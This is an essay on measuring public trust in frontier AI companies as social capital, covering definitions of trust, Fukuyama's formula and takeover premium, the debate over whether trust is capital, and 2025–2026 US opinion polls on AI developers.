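# Measuring public trust in frontier AI developers as social capital

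## Trust, social capital and the companies that build frontier AI

Public trust in frontier AI developers is the willingness of ordinary people to leave things that matter to them in the hands of a few companies. These developers, also called labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since the 1990s, many social scientists have treated trust as part of social capital, the shared norms and ties that let people cooperate. They have measured social capital with survey questions, counts of clubs and associations, and maps of who knows whom. They designed most of these tools with fellow citizens or governments in mind, not companies, so the basic terms need to be clarified before anyone uses the tools to study AI developers.

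### What trust is

Most definitions of trust involve vulnerability. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone else does, because the truster expects that person to do something important to her, whether or not she can monitor or control them. Rousseau and colleagues (1998), in *Not So Different After All*, compared how several disciplines use the word and reached a similar definition, an intention to accept vulnerability because one expects well of the other side. The OECD, which advises national statistical offices, defines trust without reference to vulnerability. Its guidelines, which Algan (2018) adopts in *Trust and social capital*, treat trust as a belief that a person or institution will behave as well as one expects.

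For AI companies, it is more useful to define trust strictly, as accepting vulnerability because one expects another party to act well. Under the looser definition, a respondent who has only heard good things about a lab and has no stake in what it does counts as trusting it.

Trust is an attitude towards another party, whereas trustworthiness means that the party would in fact act as hoped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* distinguishes the two and notes that a person can have good evidence for trusting someone who turns out not to deserve it. A survey of the public measures only trust, so it may show whether people think a company would keep its word, but it cannot show whether the company would do so.

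Mayer and colleagues name three perceived qualities that make someone seem trustworthy. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so a firm may trust a gifted analyst with the figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Their model describes one individual's trust in another at work, and it is hard to apply to a company, especially when it comes to benevolence. A lab with millions of users isn't attached to any one of them the way a mentor is to a protégé, and it has a profit motive. The model also predicts that integrity will matter most early in a relationship, when the truster has to rely on reports from third parties. Most people probably never get past that stage with an AI company.

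Usage figures are weak evidence of trust in an AI company, because several other states of mind can lead to the same behaviour. One is confidence, in the sense that Mayer and colleagues take from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Someone who leaves the house every morning without a weapon, and without considering the alternatives, is confident. Trust requires that a person sees the risk, could do otherwise and goes ahead. By that standard, a man who types his symptoms into a chatbot without thinking about where the text goes is confident in its maker. His neighbour, who has read about data leaks and types hers in anyway, may trust the company. Or she may have nobody else to ask, since people also cooperate with parties they distrust when they lack an alternative.

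Trust also differs from reliance. A broken alarm clock can disappoint the person who relies on it, but it can't betray her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think trust is reliance plus some further factor that makes betrayal possible, though they disagree about what that factor is. Annette Baier influentially argued that it is counting on the other person's goodwill. Others say that to trust is just to judge the risk low. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer is much like the broken clock, but customers can resent a company that knew about the fault and hid it. Trust in an AI system is therefore separate from trust in the company behind it, and a survey question about "AI" may measure either.

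Trust is also different from liking. A person can enjoy a company's product and admire its founder and still not want the company to hold her medical records. If the goodwill involved in trust meant friendly feeling, nobody could trust a stranger. The philosopher Karen Jones once proposed a broader reading of goodwill that included conscientiousness, but gave it up because it had come to cover almost any decent motive.

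Oversight also makes trust harder to measure. Past some threshold, the more one person watches and constrains another, the less the relationship involves trust. Mayer and colleagues give the case of an employee who works smoothly with a colleague he distrusts, because a powerful manager would punish any foul play. Suppose a respondent says she trusts a lab, and her reason is that she assumes government inspectors check its work. Her answer would be recorded as trust in the company, though much of it is trust in the inspectors.

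### Three kinds of trust

Generalized trust is trust in strangers. People show it when they ask someone they don't know in a café to watch their laptop. Surveys usually measure it by asking whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful in dealing with them. Particularized trust is trust in people one knows or considers part of one's own group, such as a neighbour who keeps the spare key. Institutional trust is trust in an organisation or office, such as a government, a court or a company. Customers show it when they take a pharmacy's pills without having them tested.

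Trust in an AI developer is institutional trust. Most philosophers accept talk of trusting institutions only to the extent that such trust resembles trust between people. Trust in companies seems to meet this condition, because companies make promises through people who can keep or break them, and customers do feel betrayed.

The best-known study of how closely the three kinds of trust are related is Newton and Zmerli (2011), *Three forms of trust and their association*, which used World Values Survey interviews with about 29,000 people in 22 democracies. It measured particularized trust by combining answers about family, neighbours and people the respondent knew personally. It measured generalized trust using answers about people of another religion, people of another nationality and people met for the first time. Its measure of institutional trust covered only political bodies: parliament,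 government, parties, the justice system, the civil service and the police.

Generalized, particularized and political trust were all positively correlated. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, generalized and particularized trust correlated at 0.49, and each correlated with political trust at 0.30. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the two kinds of social trust share about a quarter of their variation, and either one shares only about 9% with political trust. Of people with high generalized trust, 99% also had high particularized trust, but only 45% of those with high particularized trust had high generalized trust. Likewise, most people who trusted political institutions also trusted other people, but only a third to 40% of those who trusted other people trusted the institutions. Newton and Zmerli take this as evidence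 that people choose where to place their trust, rather than carrying it as a single personality trait from one part of life to the next.

So a person's trust in strangers is a poor guide to her trust in parliament, and there is no obvious reason why it should be a better guide to her trust in a technology company. The study left out private institutions, although the survey had asked about them, so it cannot show whether this is true. An OECD analysis of World Values Survey answers, reported by Algan, did include them. Trust in major companies was grouped with trust in banks, universities, and environmental and women's organisations. Trust in political institutions formed a separate group, and trust in the police, courts and armed forces formed another. This is evidence against using trust in government as a stand-in for trust in companies, but it does not show that people see an AI lab as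 they see any other large firm.

### Social capital

In *Bowling Alone* (2000), Robert Putnam traced the first known use of "social capital" to 1916, in the writing of L. J. Hanifan, a supervisor of rural schools in West Virginia, and counted at least six independent inventions of the term over the twentieth century. Portes (1998), in *Social Capital*, credits the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu with the first systematic modern analysis, published in 1980 and little read in English. Bourdieu meant the resources a person can reach through a lasting network of acquaintance. The economist Glenn Loury had used the term in 1977 to explain how poorer connections to the labour market held young black workers back. James Coleman made it familiar in American sociology in the late 1980s, and Putnam and Francis Fukuyama brought it to a much wider public. Over time, its meaning expanded from an asset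 of individuals and families to a feature of cities and nations, and Portes warned that a term applied to so much might soon mean very little.

Coleman, Putnam and Fukuyama defined social capital differently. Coleman (1988), in *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital*, defined it by its function, as any aspect of social structure that helps the people or organisations within it to act. One of his examples is the wholesale diamond trade in New York, where a merchant will let a rival inspect a bag of stones in private, with no contract or insurance. The merchants live in one community, pray in the same synagogues and marry into each other's families, and a thief would lose those ties. Putnam defined social capital as connections among individuals, together with the norms of reciprocity and trustworthiness that grow out of them. His earlier article of 1995, quoted in the glossary of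 the research project InterPARES Trust, had also included "social trust" in the definition. Fukuyama (1999), in *Social Capital and Civil Society*, gave the narrowest definition, an informal norm that promotes cooperation and that people actually practise in their dealings with each other. On this account, trust is a result of social capital and not part of it. In his 1995 book *Trust*, he had instead treated trust as the source, writing that social capital "arises from the prevalence of trust in a society", as quoted in the Minneapolis Fed's review.

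The disagreement matters when using trust surveys to measure social capital. If trust is an ingredient of social capital, a survey measures part of the stock directly, but if trust is a by-product, the survey measures a symptom that could have other causes. Fukuyama uses the term "radius of trust" for the circle of people among whom a group's cooperative norms apply. The diamond merchants' circle is small and tight. It is far from clear whether any such circle includes both an AI company and the public.

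### What people might trust a developer with

People rarely trust anyone in all matters. The political scientist Russell Hardin, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, described trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. Survey questions often don't specify X. Algan notes that someone asked how much she trusts the government may think of its competence, its honesty or its policies, and answer differently in each case. If asked about an AI developer, she could have at least four things in mind.

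She may be thinking of whether the product works. This is mostly a matter of ability, and users get some evidence about it every day, though they will miss a confidently stated error in a subject they don't know.

A survey respondent asked whether she trusts an AI company may be thinking of her data. Users give these companies private conversations, work documents and sometimes health details, and depend on them to store the material safely and use it only as promised. Users cannot see whether the companies do so, and a breach may come to light only years later, if at all.

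Safety decisions are an unusual thing to trust a company with. A developer decides how long to test a new model, which test results would be bad enough to hold it back, and whether to release it anyway when a competitor has just released a model. Bad decisions can harm people who have never used the company's products and so can't respond by closing an account. Under Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence, it is doubtful whether these people can trust the company at all, since they have no choice to make as customers. They can still make a political choice, either to tolerate the company's discretion or to press for laws that limit it.

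The last object of trust is truthfulness towards regulators. The public depends here on what the company tells officials, who can act only on what they know. The developer nearly always knows more about its models than they do. This kind of trust has little to do with the company's ability, since a very capable company could mislead a regulator more easily than a less capable one.

This last dependence is the main reason to measure public trust. Governance of frontier AI relies partly on what developers say about themselves. They run many of the tests on their own models, write the safety policies they promise to follow, and decide much of what to publish about both. Outsiders check some of this work. Fukuyama argued that cooperative norms save money in such situations, because no contract foresees every contingency and parties without goodwill must pay to monitor, negotiate, litigate and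 enforce. Algan adds that people who trust their institutions comply more readily with rules and make it easier for governments to carry out policies with short-term drawbacks. If public trust in AI developers worked in a similar way, it would be a governance input, meaning that rules and oversight would need it to work and officials could measure it and plan around it.

Taking a company's word saves money only if its word is reliable, so oversight depends on developers being trustworthy, and public opinion is at best indirect evidence of that. A higher level of measured trust is therefore not necessarily better. A public that trusts a dishonest company may be worse off than a suspicious one, because it will not ask for the checks that would catch the dishonesty.

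Two questions need answers before anyone uses a figure for public trust in AI developers. The first is whether existing measures keep their meaning and predictive value when the object of trust changes from fellow citizens or governments to AI developers. The second is whether the trust they measure is a resource, meaning that it is steady enough to plan around and that oversight would work better or worse if it changed. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the other. For example, a survey could accurately track public trust in a lab and find that it changes with the month's headlines and that nobody acts on it.

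## Theory: Fukuyama's measures and whether trust in a company counts as capital

Fukuyama's 1995 book *Trust* sorted countries into high-trust and low-trust societies and treated social capital as something a country could accumulate, but it gave no way to measure how much any country had. *The Limits of Trust*, a review in The National Interest, called this a serious shortcoming, since "more" and "less" mean little without a metric. In a 1999 paper for an IMF conference, Fukuyama gave a formula for a society's total stock of social capital but concluded that nobody could obtain the values it requires. The formula is still useful because it sets out what the stock would consist of, so one can check whether public trust in an AI company is part of it.

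### The formula

Fukuyama started from Robert Putnam's approach, which was to count the members of clubs, leagues and societies. Let n be the number of members in a group and t the number of groups in the society. The simplest measure of social capital, SC, adds up all the memberships:

SC = n₁ + n₂ + … + nₜ

Group size matters because it limits what a group can do. A family can raise children and run a restaurant but can't manufacture semiconductors. The number of groups also matters, but nobody knows how many there are. The US Department of Commerce estimated in 1949 that the country had 201,000 voluntary associations, and Lester Salamon estimated that it had 1.14 million nonprofits in 1989. Informal circles of friends and colleagues are even harder to count. The Yankee City study, which tried to count every group in one American community, found about 22,000 groups among 17,000 people.

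Some groups can do much more together than others of the same size. Fukuyama noted that bowling leagues can't storm beaches or lobby Congress. He therefore multiplied each group's size by a coefficient c for cohesion, which reflects how difficult a task the group can take on and how well it holds together under stress. No accepted method exists for measuring c, so an outside observer would have to judge it group by group.

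Fukuyama then multiplied by the radius of trust, rp. The radius equals 1 when a group's cooperative norms apply among all its members, as they do in most families. It is below 1 when they apply only among some members. The American Association of Retired Persons had more than 33 million members, but most only paid dues and received a newsletter, and the norms may have held only among the headquarters staff. The radius is above 1 when members apply the same norms to outsiders. His example was Max Weber's Puritans, who had a duty to be honest with everyone, not only each other.

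The last term is the radius of distrust, rn. Strong bonds inside a group can make its members less able to trust outsiders or work with them. Fukuyama set rn at 1 or more and divided by it, so the full formula is:

SC = the sum, over all groups, of (n × c × rp ÷ rn)

Fukuyama expected cohesion and distrust of outsiders to rise together in many groups. He named the Marines and the Mormon Church as groups whose strong internal bonds separate members from everyone else. The best case would be something like a profession that binds its members to shared standards without making them suspicious of other professions.

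### The formula applied to a lab

Suppose an AI lab has 4,000 employees who work well together, and an observer rates their cohesion at 0.8. Their cooperative norms apply among all of them, so rp is 1, but they are secretive and wary of outsiders, so rn is 2. The lab adds 4,000 × 0.8 × 1 ÷ 2 = 1,600 to the society's social capital. If the employees lost their wariness and rn fell to 1, the figure would double to 3,200, even though the lab had hired nobody and its staff cooperated no better with each other. The table gives these two cases and two more, all with invented numbers.

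| The lab's staff | n | c | rp | rn | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with each other, distrust outsiders | 4,000 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 1,600 |
| Cooperate with each other, don't distrust outsiders | 4,000 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 3,200 |
| Only a quarter share the norms, distrust outsiders | 4,000 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 2 | 400 |
| Extend the norms to outsiders | 4,000 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1 | 4,800 |

None of the four terms depends on what outsiders think of the lab, which is what an opinion poll measures. The formula tracks how far a group's members cooperate outward, so if a scandal cut the share of the public that trusts the lab from 60% to 20%, the lab's figure would stay the same unless its employees also began to treat each other or outsiders differently. The lab's users, who may number in the hundreds of millions, don't count towards n, because using a product doesn't make them members of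 a group.

Regulators, journalists and academics will probably trust a lab more if its staff deal openly with them rather than treating them as enemies. To test that guess, a researcher would need a separate measure of the public's trust, which Fukuyama's formula doesn't provide.

It is also very sensitive to judgement. Suppose observers of the same lab choose different values within ranges that seem reasonable: 0.6 to 0.9 for c, 0.5 to 1.5 for rp, and 1 to 4 for rn. Because the terms multiply, the result could be anywhere from 300 to 5,400, an eighteenfold range.

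Another flaw in the arithmetic is that dividing by rn can shrink a group's contribution towards zero but never make it negative, even though Fukuyama regarded groups such as the Mafia as a liability to the society around them. If nothing else changed, a society that gained a criminal gang would therefore score slightly higher than before. A lab that deceived the public would also still add to the total.

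Fukuyama's formula does not transfer to public trust in AI developers. At best, it could describe how well a lab's staff cooperate with each other and with people outside the lab. A regulator might well want to know that, but would have to study the staff to find out.

### Surveys and social problems

Fukuyama judged a believable census of social capital nearly impossible, because it would mean multiplying numbers that are either subjective estimates or don't exist. He turned to surveys instead, without much enthusiasm. Answers vary with the wording of the question and with who asks it, and many countries and periods have no consistent data. The standard question about whether most people can be trusted also gives little precise information about the radius of trust, since it doesn't separate relatives and fellow believers from strangers. Jan Delhey and colleagues later devised a way to estimate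 the radius from survey answers.

By Fukuyama's 1999 definition, trust is a product of social capital, so a high trust score for an AI company is evidence of social capital only if it results from an informal norm that the company and the public actually practise with each other. His account of where norms come from suggests when this could happen. Economists explain norms with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Cheating is the better choice if they play only once, but over many rounds each player can answer cooperation with cooperation and cheating with cheating, which makes a reputation for honesty valuable.

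A lab and a regular user are in something like a repeated game over the quality of the answers she gets. She notices many of the bad ones and can leave, but she can't punish cheating she can't see. The game therefore gives the lab much less reason to be honest about its safety tests or its handling of her data, and norms in those areas would have to come from somewhere else. Fukuyama thought that authority, religion and tradition produced more norms than bargaining did. He also thought that professional training could pass norms on, as when medical students learn the Hippocratic oath, but AI researchers swear no comparable oath.

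In his 1997 Tanner Lectures, Fukuyama suggested measuring the absence of social capital. Figures on crime, litigation, tax evasion and family breakdown are much easier to find than figures on cooperation, and each presumably reflects a failure of cooperative norms. He also saw that the approach is flawed because it ignores how social capital is distributed. Judging a country's social capital by its social problems is like judging its wealth by its poverty, which would make the United States look like one of the poorest countries in the OECD.

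Researchers could apply the same method to AI companies by counting lawsuits, formal complaints and disclosures by unhappy employees. They would need to divide the counts by the number of users or staff, because a larger company will attract more complaints at any level of trust. Even then, a lab could have millions of contented users and a small group it had badly harmed. Lawsuits depend both on what a company has done and on what people believe about it, so the result would mix trust with trustworthiness.

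### The takeover premium

The IMF paper also proposes a measure for companies. A buyer who takes over a firm usually pays more than its market price. Suppose the buyer pays $13 billion for shares that were worth $10 billion before the offer, and $2 billion of the difference reflects the savings it expects from combining two businesses. If the firm's equipment and the outlook for its market haven't changed, the remaining $1 billion is what the buyer thinks better management will be worth. Some of that comes from the skill of individual managers. Fukuyama argued that a significant part of the rest must be social capital, because effective management is just efficient coordination.

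The measure is odd even for an ordinary firm. The $1 billion is the value of the improvement the buyer hopes to make, so a firm whose staff already cooperated perfectly might earn no premium. Fukuyama also thought markets tended to undervalue social capital. When a buyer cuts jobs after a merger, investors can easily see the wage savings, but not the damage to trust among the workers who remain.

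The measure is also hard to apply to AI companies. A privately held lab has no daily share price to compare with a takeover offer, and neither does a lab inside a larger group, such as Google DeepMind within Alphabet. A buyer would be paying for chips, trained models and a few sought-after researchers, and betting on how large the AI market will become. A modest error in that bet could easily outweigh any value due to cooperation. Even without these obstacles, the measure would concern cooperation among the company's own people. Public opinion of the company belongs with brand names and goodwill, which Fukuyama listed as separate intangible assets.

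Economists have asked whether a firm can sell that kind of reputation. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, built a model in which a firm's only asset is its name, which sums up its past conduct. Names trade at a price when customers can't see that a firm has changed hands. Hakenes and Peitz (2004) found that owners could sell a reputation even when customers see the change, and that firms with good owners sell for more. The price of an AI company's name would therefore be closer to a measure of trust than the takeover premium is. But it would reflect only customers' trust, since people who will never buy from the company add nothing to the price. It would also be poor evidence of trustworthiness, because in Tadelis's model good firms are never the only buyers of good names.

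Fukuyama's takeover premium does not work as a measure of public trust in frontier AI developers. If anyone could isolate the price of a company's name, that price could measure customers' trust, but governance is also concerned with people who aren't customers.

### Is trust in a company capital?

Fukuyama assumed that social capital was a form of capital. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow disagreed in two pieces for a 1999 World Bank volume. Sobel (2002) reviewed the volume and set out their case in *Can We Trust Social Capital?*

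According to Arrow, capital lasts over time, people create it by giving something up now for a later benefit, and its owner can transfer it to someone else. A machine has all three characteristics. Social capital lasts, but Arrow thought people mostly form their networks for reasons other than economic gain, and they can't transfer those networks to a buyer.

Solow's objection was more about accounting. He called the term social capital "an attempt to gain conviction from a bad analogy". An economist can value a stock of machines by adding up past investment and subtracting depreciation, and can calculate its rate of return. It is hard to see how anyone would do either for social capital.

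Sobel answered part of Arrow's case. People often join clubs and do favours in the hope of later benefits. A shopkeeper can sell her shop without destroying her customers' trust in what it sells. Requiring capital to be transferable would also exclude human capital, which economists accept as capital even though a surgeon can't sell her skill.

In *Is Social Capital Really Capital?*, Robison, Schmid and Siles (2002) defended the term more fully. They imagined someone who lives on apples she picks by hand. She can eat fewer today and either gain time to build a picking machine or give some apples to a friend, who may help her later. Either way she makes a sacrifice and gets something back. They also rejected the idea that capital has to do good, since a steel plant that produces smoke is still capital.

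Their defence helps little with AI companies because it depends on a narrow definition. Robison and colleagues define social capital as one party's sympathy for another, which may bring the second party better treatment than an exchange relationship would. A subscriber who expects a chatbot to do what she paid for is in an exchange relationship with its maker. Most trust in an AI company would therefore not be social capital under this definition.

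In one respect, trust in a company fits Arrow's description better than friendship does. A company can build trust deliberately, by spending money on security or turning down profitable business, and can sell it along with the company's name. But this makes the trust look like the company's own asset. *Measurement of Social Capital*, a chapter on national wealth accounts, notes that the international rules for those accounts recognise an asset only if it has an owner who benefits from it, and that social capital does not easily meet this requirement. Trust in a lab meets it more easily, since the lab is the obvious owner. The public gains from the lab's good name only if that name has some wider effect, such as making honest dealing with regulators more likely.

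Fukuyama regarded social capital as a private good with many side effects on other people, some good and some bad. He rejected James Coleman's argument that it was a public good, which markets would supply too little of. On Fukuyama's view, a lab will look after its reputation without any help, and governance should be concerned with the side effects. For example, a lab that broke a promise might also damage trust in its competitors, and it wouldn't suffer the harm done to them.

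Nobody has fully answered Solow. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how farmers share irrigation water, accepted his points but kept the term, adding that social capital grows with use, whereas machines wear out. The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta called social capital "fiendishly difficult to measure", and blamed this more on uncertainty about what to measure than on a lack of data. Knowles (2005), in *The Future of Social Capital in Development Economics Research*, suggested that "informal institutions" might be a more accurate name, but didn't expect it to catch on. Hodgson (2014), in *What is Capital?*, pointed out that capital originally meant money invested in a business, or available to invest, and asked whether economists and sociologists should go back to that meaning.

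Arrow and Solow made the stronger case against the word "capital", but Sobel seems right that a badly chosen word isn't a reason to stop studying trust, norms and networks. Even if trust isn't capital in the economist's sense, officials need to know whether they can rely on it as a resource when they plan. The answer depends partly on what they think trust does.

### Trust as a stock that lowers costs

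Fukuyama and Putnam think trust, or the norms behind it, makes cooperation easier. Fukuyama added that informal norms matter more as work becomes more complex. A skilled software engineer often knows much more about her own productivity than her supervisor does, so professional standards control her work better than close monitoring would. A regulator overseeing a frontier lab is in a similar position to that supervisor.

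Fukuyama also saw how delegation can fail. Many factories had moved decisions from managers to workers on the factory floor, which was efficient as long as the two groups trusted each other. In the General Motors strikes of 1996 and 1998, a single angry local union shut down the company's entire North American operations.

Fukuyama has since warned, in the podcast episode *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, that people will hand too much authority to machines. In an interview, Aarhus University's *Fukuyama* (2026), he said the greatest fear about AI was inequality, with a few people becoming fabulously rich while others lose their livelihoods, and he recommended waiting to see what effects AI has. He was in Aarhus to discuss the importance of trust in society, but he didn't apply his theory of trust to AI companies in the interview.

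Sobel, following Portes and others, noted that the claim that trust lowers costs easily becomes circular if a group's success is the only evidence of the social capital said to explain it. He also argued that other arrangements can serve the same purpose as trust. The writer Jane Jacobs described a New York delicatessen owner, Joe Cornacchia, who kept his neighbours' apartment keys as a favour, and she thought that no formal service could replace him. Sobel supposed that forty years later a salaried doorman would hold the keys.

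An experiment by Toshio Yamagishi, which Sobel describes, shows how a formal arrangement can make up for low trust. Yamagishi put people into groups of four and gave each person fifty cents. They decided in secret how much to give to the others, and he doubled each gift and split it among the other three. People whose survey answers were more trusting gave more, and Americans gave more than Japanese participants. Yamagishi then let participants pay into a fund to punish whoever gave least, and that person lost twice the amount in the fund. The less trusting people paid more into the fund, everyone's gifts rose, and the Japanese groups earned more than they had without it.

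So people who trust each other less can still cooperate if they can pay for enforcement. But the experiment was small and the stakes were trivial. It was also easy to identify the person who had given least, whereas regulators often may not know which AI lab has cut its safety testing. If enforcement can replace trust only when misconduct is visible, trust will matter most where outsiders can't check a lab's conduct, which is also where the public has the least evidence that the lab deserves it.

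### Trust as a judgement about interests

Russell Hardin rejected the idea that trust is a stock. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) he described it as "encapsulated interest", meaning that I trust you on some matter if I think you will consider my interests because you want our relationship to continue. Such trust is a judgement about one party's motives, which can be correct or mistaken, and a society can't accumulate it and use it for something else. Hardin doubted that most citizens know enough about their governments to trust them in this sense, and the same doubt applies to AI companies.

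Hardin, Karen Cook and Margaret Levi argued in *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005) that much cooperation in large societies doesn't depend on trust. People can deal with a bank they know little about because laws, inspectors and competitors limit what it can do to them. On this view, low trust in AI developers isn't a problem in itself, and it matters more whether a lab's interests include the public's. A lab has a reason to consider a paying customer's interests because it wants her to renew. It may have little reason to consider the interests of someone who never uses its models but could be harmed by a badly tested one, unless the law makes it pay for the harm.

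On Hardin's account, if 40% of people say in a poll that they trust a lab, that figure is the share who have made a favourable guess about its motives. Anyone using the figure would need to know what people based their guesses on.

### Trust that is well placed

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that more trust is a poor aim. She said people should trust the trustworthy but not the untrustworthy, and that they need evidence they can assess to do this. The political scientist Pippa Norris made a related argument in *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022), that credulous trust in institutions that don't deserve it is an error, and so is cynical mistrust of institutions that do.

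An average level of trust can't show whether people trust labs that don't deserve it or distrust labs that do. Take two labs, one that keeps its promises and one that breaks them. If half the public trusts each lab, the average is 50%, and people have judged no better than chance. If 80% trust the honest lab and 20% the dishonest one, the average is still 50%, but most people have judged each lab correctly. Telling the two cases apart requires a trust figure for each lab and separate evidence of how each has behaved.

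This last approach fits the governance of AI best, because the harm from trusting a dishonest developer could be serious. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to establish which developers are trustworthy before judging whether the public's trust is well placed. If inspectors could establish that reliably, the government could act on their findings directly and would need the public's opinion less. Fukuyama's claim is the easiest of the three to test, because it implies that oversight should become slower or more expensive when trust falls.

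### Four tests of a resource

The dispute over the word "capital" suggests four tests of whether trust in AI developers is a resource that governance can rely on. The trust must be measurable, it must persist, known actions must build or deplete it, and outcomes must depend on it. Arrow's requirement that an owner be able to transfer capital is not one of the tests, because a regulator doesn't need to transfer the public's trust.

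The measurement requirement comes from Solow. Trust doesn't need a dollar value to meet it, but repeated surveys have to give comparable answers about the developers, not about AI in general or the government. Official measures of social capital differ on whether to include trust in companies. *Measurement of Social Capital* describes an index that the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress built for the American states. One of the index's indicators is the share of adults with at least some confidence that corporations will do what is right. The UK's Office for National Statistics uses 25 indicators, which include trust in the national government but not trust in companies.

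Persistence is the only characteristic of capital that Arrow granted to social capital. A regulator who plans two years ahead needs some assurance that trust won't collapse in that time for reasons unrelated to her actions or the companies'. Small monthly changes wouldn't matter much if trust usually returned to its earlier level.

The test of known actions is a looser form of Arrow's point about sacrifice and Solow's about investment. It requires only that somebody knows what raises or lowers trust, whether or not anyone builds it deliberately. Fukuyama thought governments had few obvious ways to create social capital, apart from education and basic services such as public safety, and that they could destroy it by taking over too much of what people had organised for themselves. Companies may have more influence over how much the public trusts them, but it would take evidence to show which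 of their actions work.

It is hardest to establish that outcomes depend on trust. Solow wanted a rate of return, and the equivalent here would be a measurable difference in how well oversight works when trust is higher or lower. To avoid the circularity that Sobel described, researchers have to measure the outcome separately from the trust. They also have to ask what would happen without trust, because if inspection could do the same job at a similar cost, a fall in public trust would do little damage to oversight.

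## Opinion polls: what people are asked about AI developers and what they answer

In polls taken between late 2025 and late 2026, from 8% to 38% of Americans said they trust AI companies or their products. Much of that spread arises because pollsters asked about different tasks and companies, offered different answer choices, and counted people with no opinion differently.

### What the polls asked

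In February 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked people how much confidence they had in "U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" and in the government to regulate AI effectively. It asked the two questions in random order. The table gives the answers in per cent.

| Confidence in | A great deal | Quite a bit | Some | Not too much | None | Not sure |
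|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2 | 6 | 25 | 38 | 21 | 6 |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 1 | 4 | 20 | 41 | 26 | 7 |

Pew's report on the survey, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), summarized the result for companies as 59% having little or no confidence. It could equally have reported that a third had at least some confidence, or that only 8% had more than "some".

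Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first results of its survey series, Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026). Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The figure was 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic's announcement paraphrases the question and doesn't list the answer options, but respondents could evidently choose more than one institution, since the five figures add up to 117%.

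*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes two question formats used by the polling company Morning Consult. In the first, respondents said whether each of 16 people and institutions could be trusted to use AI responsibly. AI companies had a net score of −14, which is the percentage who said yes minus the percentage who said no. In the second, respondents said how much they trusted a named brand, such as OpenAI, "to do the right thing", with five possible answers: a lot, some, not much, not at all, or don't know.

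In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people picked the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%, and 17% trusted none of the options. In YouGov's November poll, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), the only question was how trustworthy people rate the leaders of major AI companies.

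Other large polls about AI leave developers out. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) prints every question from a summer survey, and none is about trust in companies. The closest question is about regulation, and 68% thought the government had done too little of it. Respondents might think so because they distrust developers, or because they believe even honest companies need rules. An autumn poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked whom people trusted to handle AI, but *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the answers only for the two political parties.

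According to *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026), Pew's December report covers the effects people expect from AI, their views on regulation and how much control they feel they have. Its stated subjects do not include confidence in companies, so Pew's February figure is the one to use for that.

| Survey | Respondents | Fieldwork | How the pollster found them | Trust in AI companies? |
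|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51,993 | 1 Nov–11 Dec 2025 | YouGov's opt-in online panel | Yes |
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 | 17–23 Feb 2026 | Randomly recruited panel | Yes |
| Laughlin, brands | 700–5,000 a month per brand | Mar–Apr 2026 | Not stated | Yes, by name |
| Laughlin, institutions | 1,048 | 6 May 2026 | Not stated | Yes |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 | 16 June–19 July 2026 | Randomly recruited panel | No |
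| Labow | 2,140 | 24–28 Sept 2026 | Randomly recruited panel | None reported |
| Park | 5,273 | 12–18 Oct 2026 | Randomly recruited panel | Not a stated subject |

### Trust to do what

Morning Consult's respondents rated AI companies above governments. In Laughlin's figures, AI companies scored −14, state and local governments −22, and the federal government −28. Anthropic's respondents, however, rated AI companies below governments and last of the five institutions in the survey.

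Both results can be right, because the tasks differ. Using AI responsibly depends partly on competence, and a company that builds AI has an obvious advantage in that over a government department. Deciding how the technology develops is a matter of power, because it affects people who will never be customers and the company profits from its own decisions. Respondents may well think the companies are competent and still not want them in charge. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, ability matters more for using AI, while benevolence and integrity matter more for deciding its future. This is only a likely explanation, because the polls didn't ask people for their reasons.

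Pew found that 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it. The lower figure for companies doesn't necessarily mean that people prefer them to the government, because the questions were about different tasks. A person could think that companies build AI badly and that the government regulates it worse, and still want the government to have the final say.

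Independent experts scored highest in both surveys that listed them, with 43% in Anthropic's and 48% in Navigator's. The label probably helps, because "independent" and "expert" are both favorable words and respondents can picture whomever they like. Respondents can hold the federal government's record against it, but the new federal agency in Navigator's survey doesn't exist yet and so has no record. The figures for experts reflect support for the general idea of outside experts, and a particular institute might score much lower.

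Of the things people might trust a developer with, the polls cover some better than others. On whether the product works, 45% of people who don't use chatbots told Pew that distrust of the information was a major reason. On data, 54% of the same group named worry about how their personal information is used. Anthropic's question comes closest to covering safety decisions. Laughlin reports that 13% of Americans agreed that AI companies were sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products might do.

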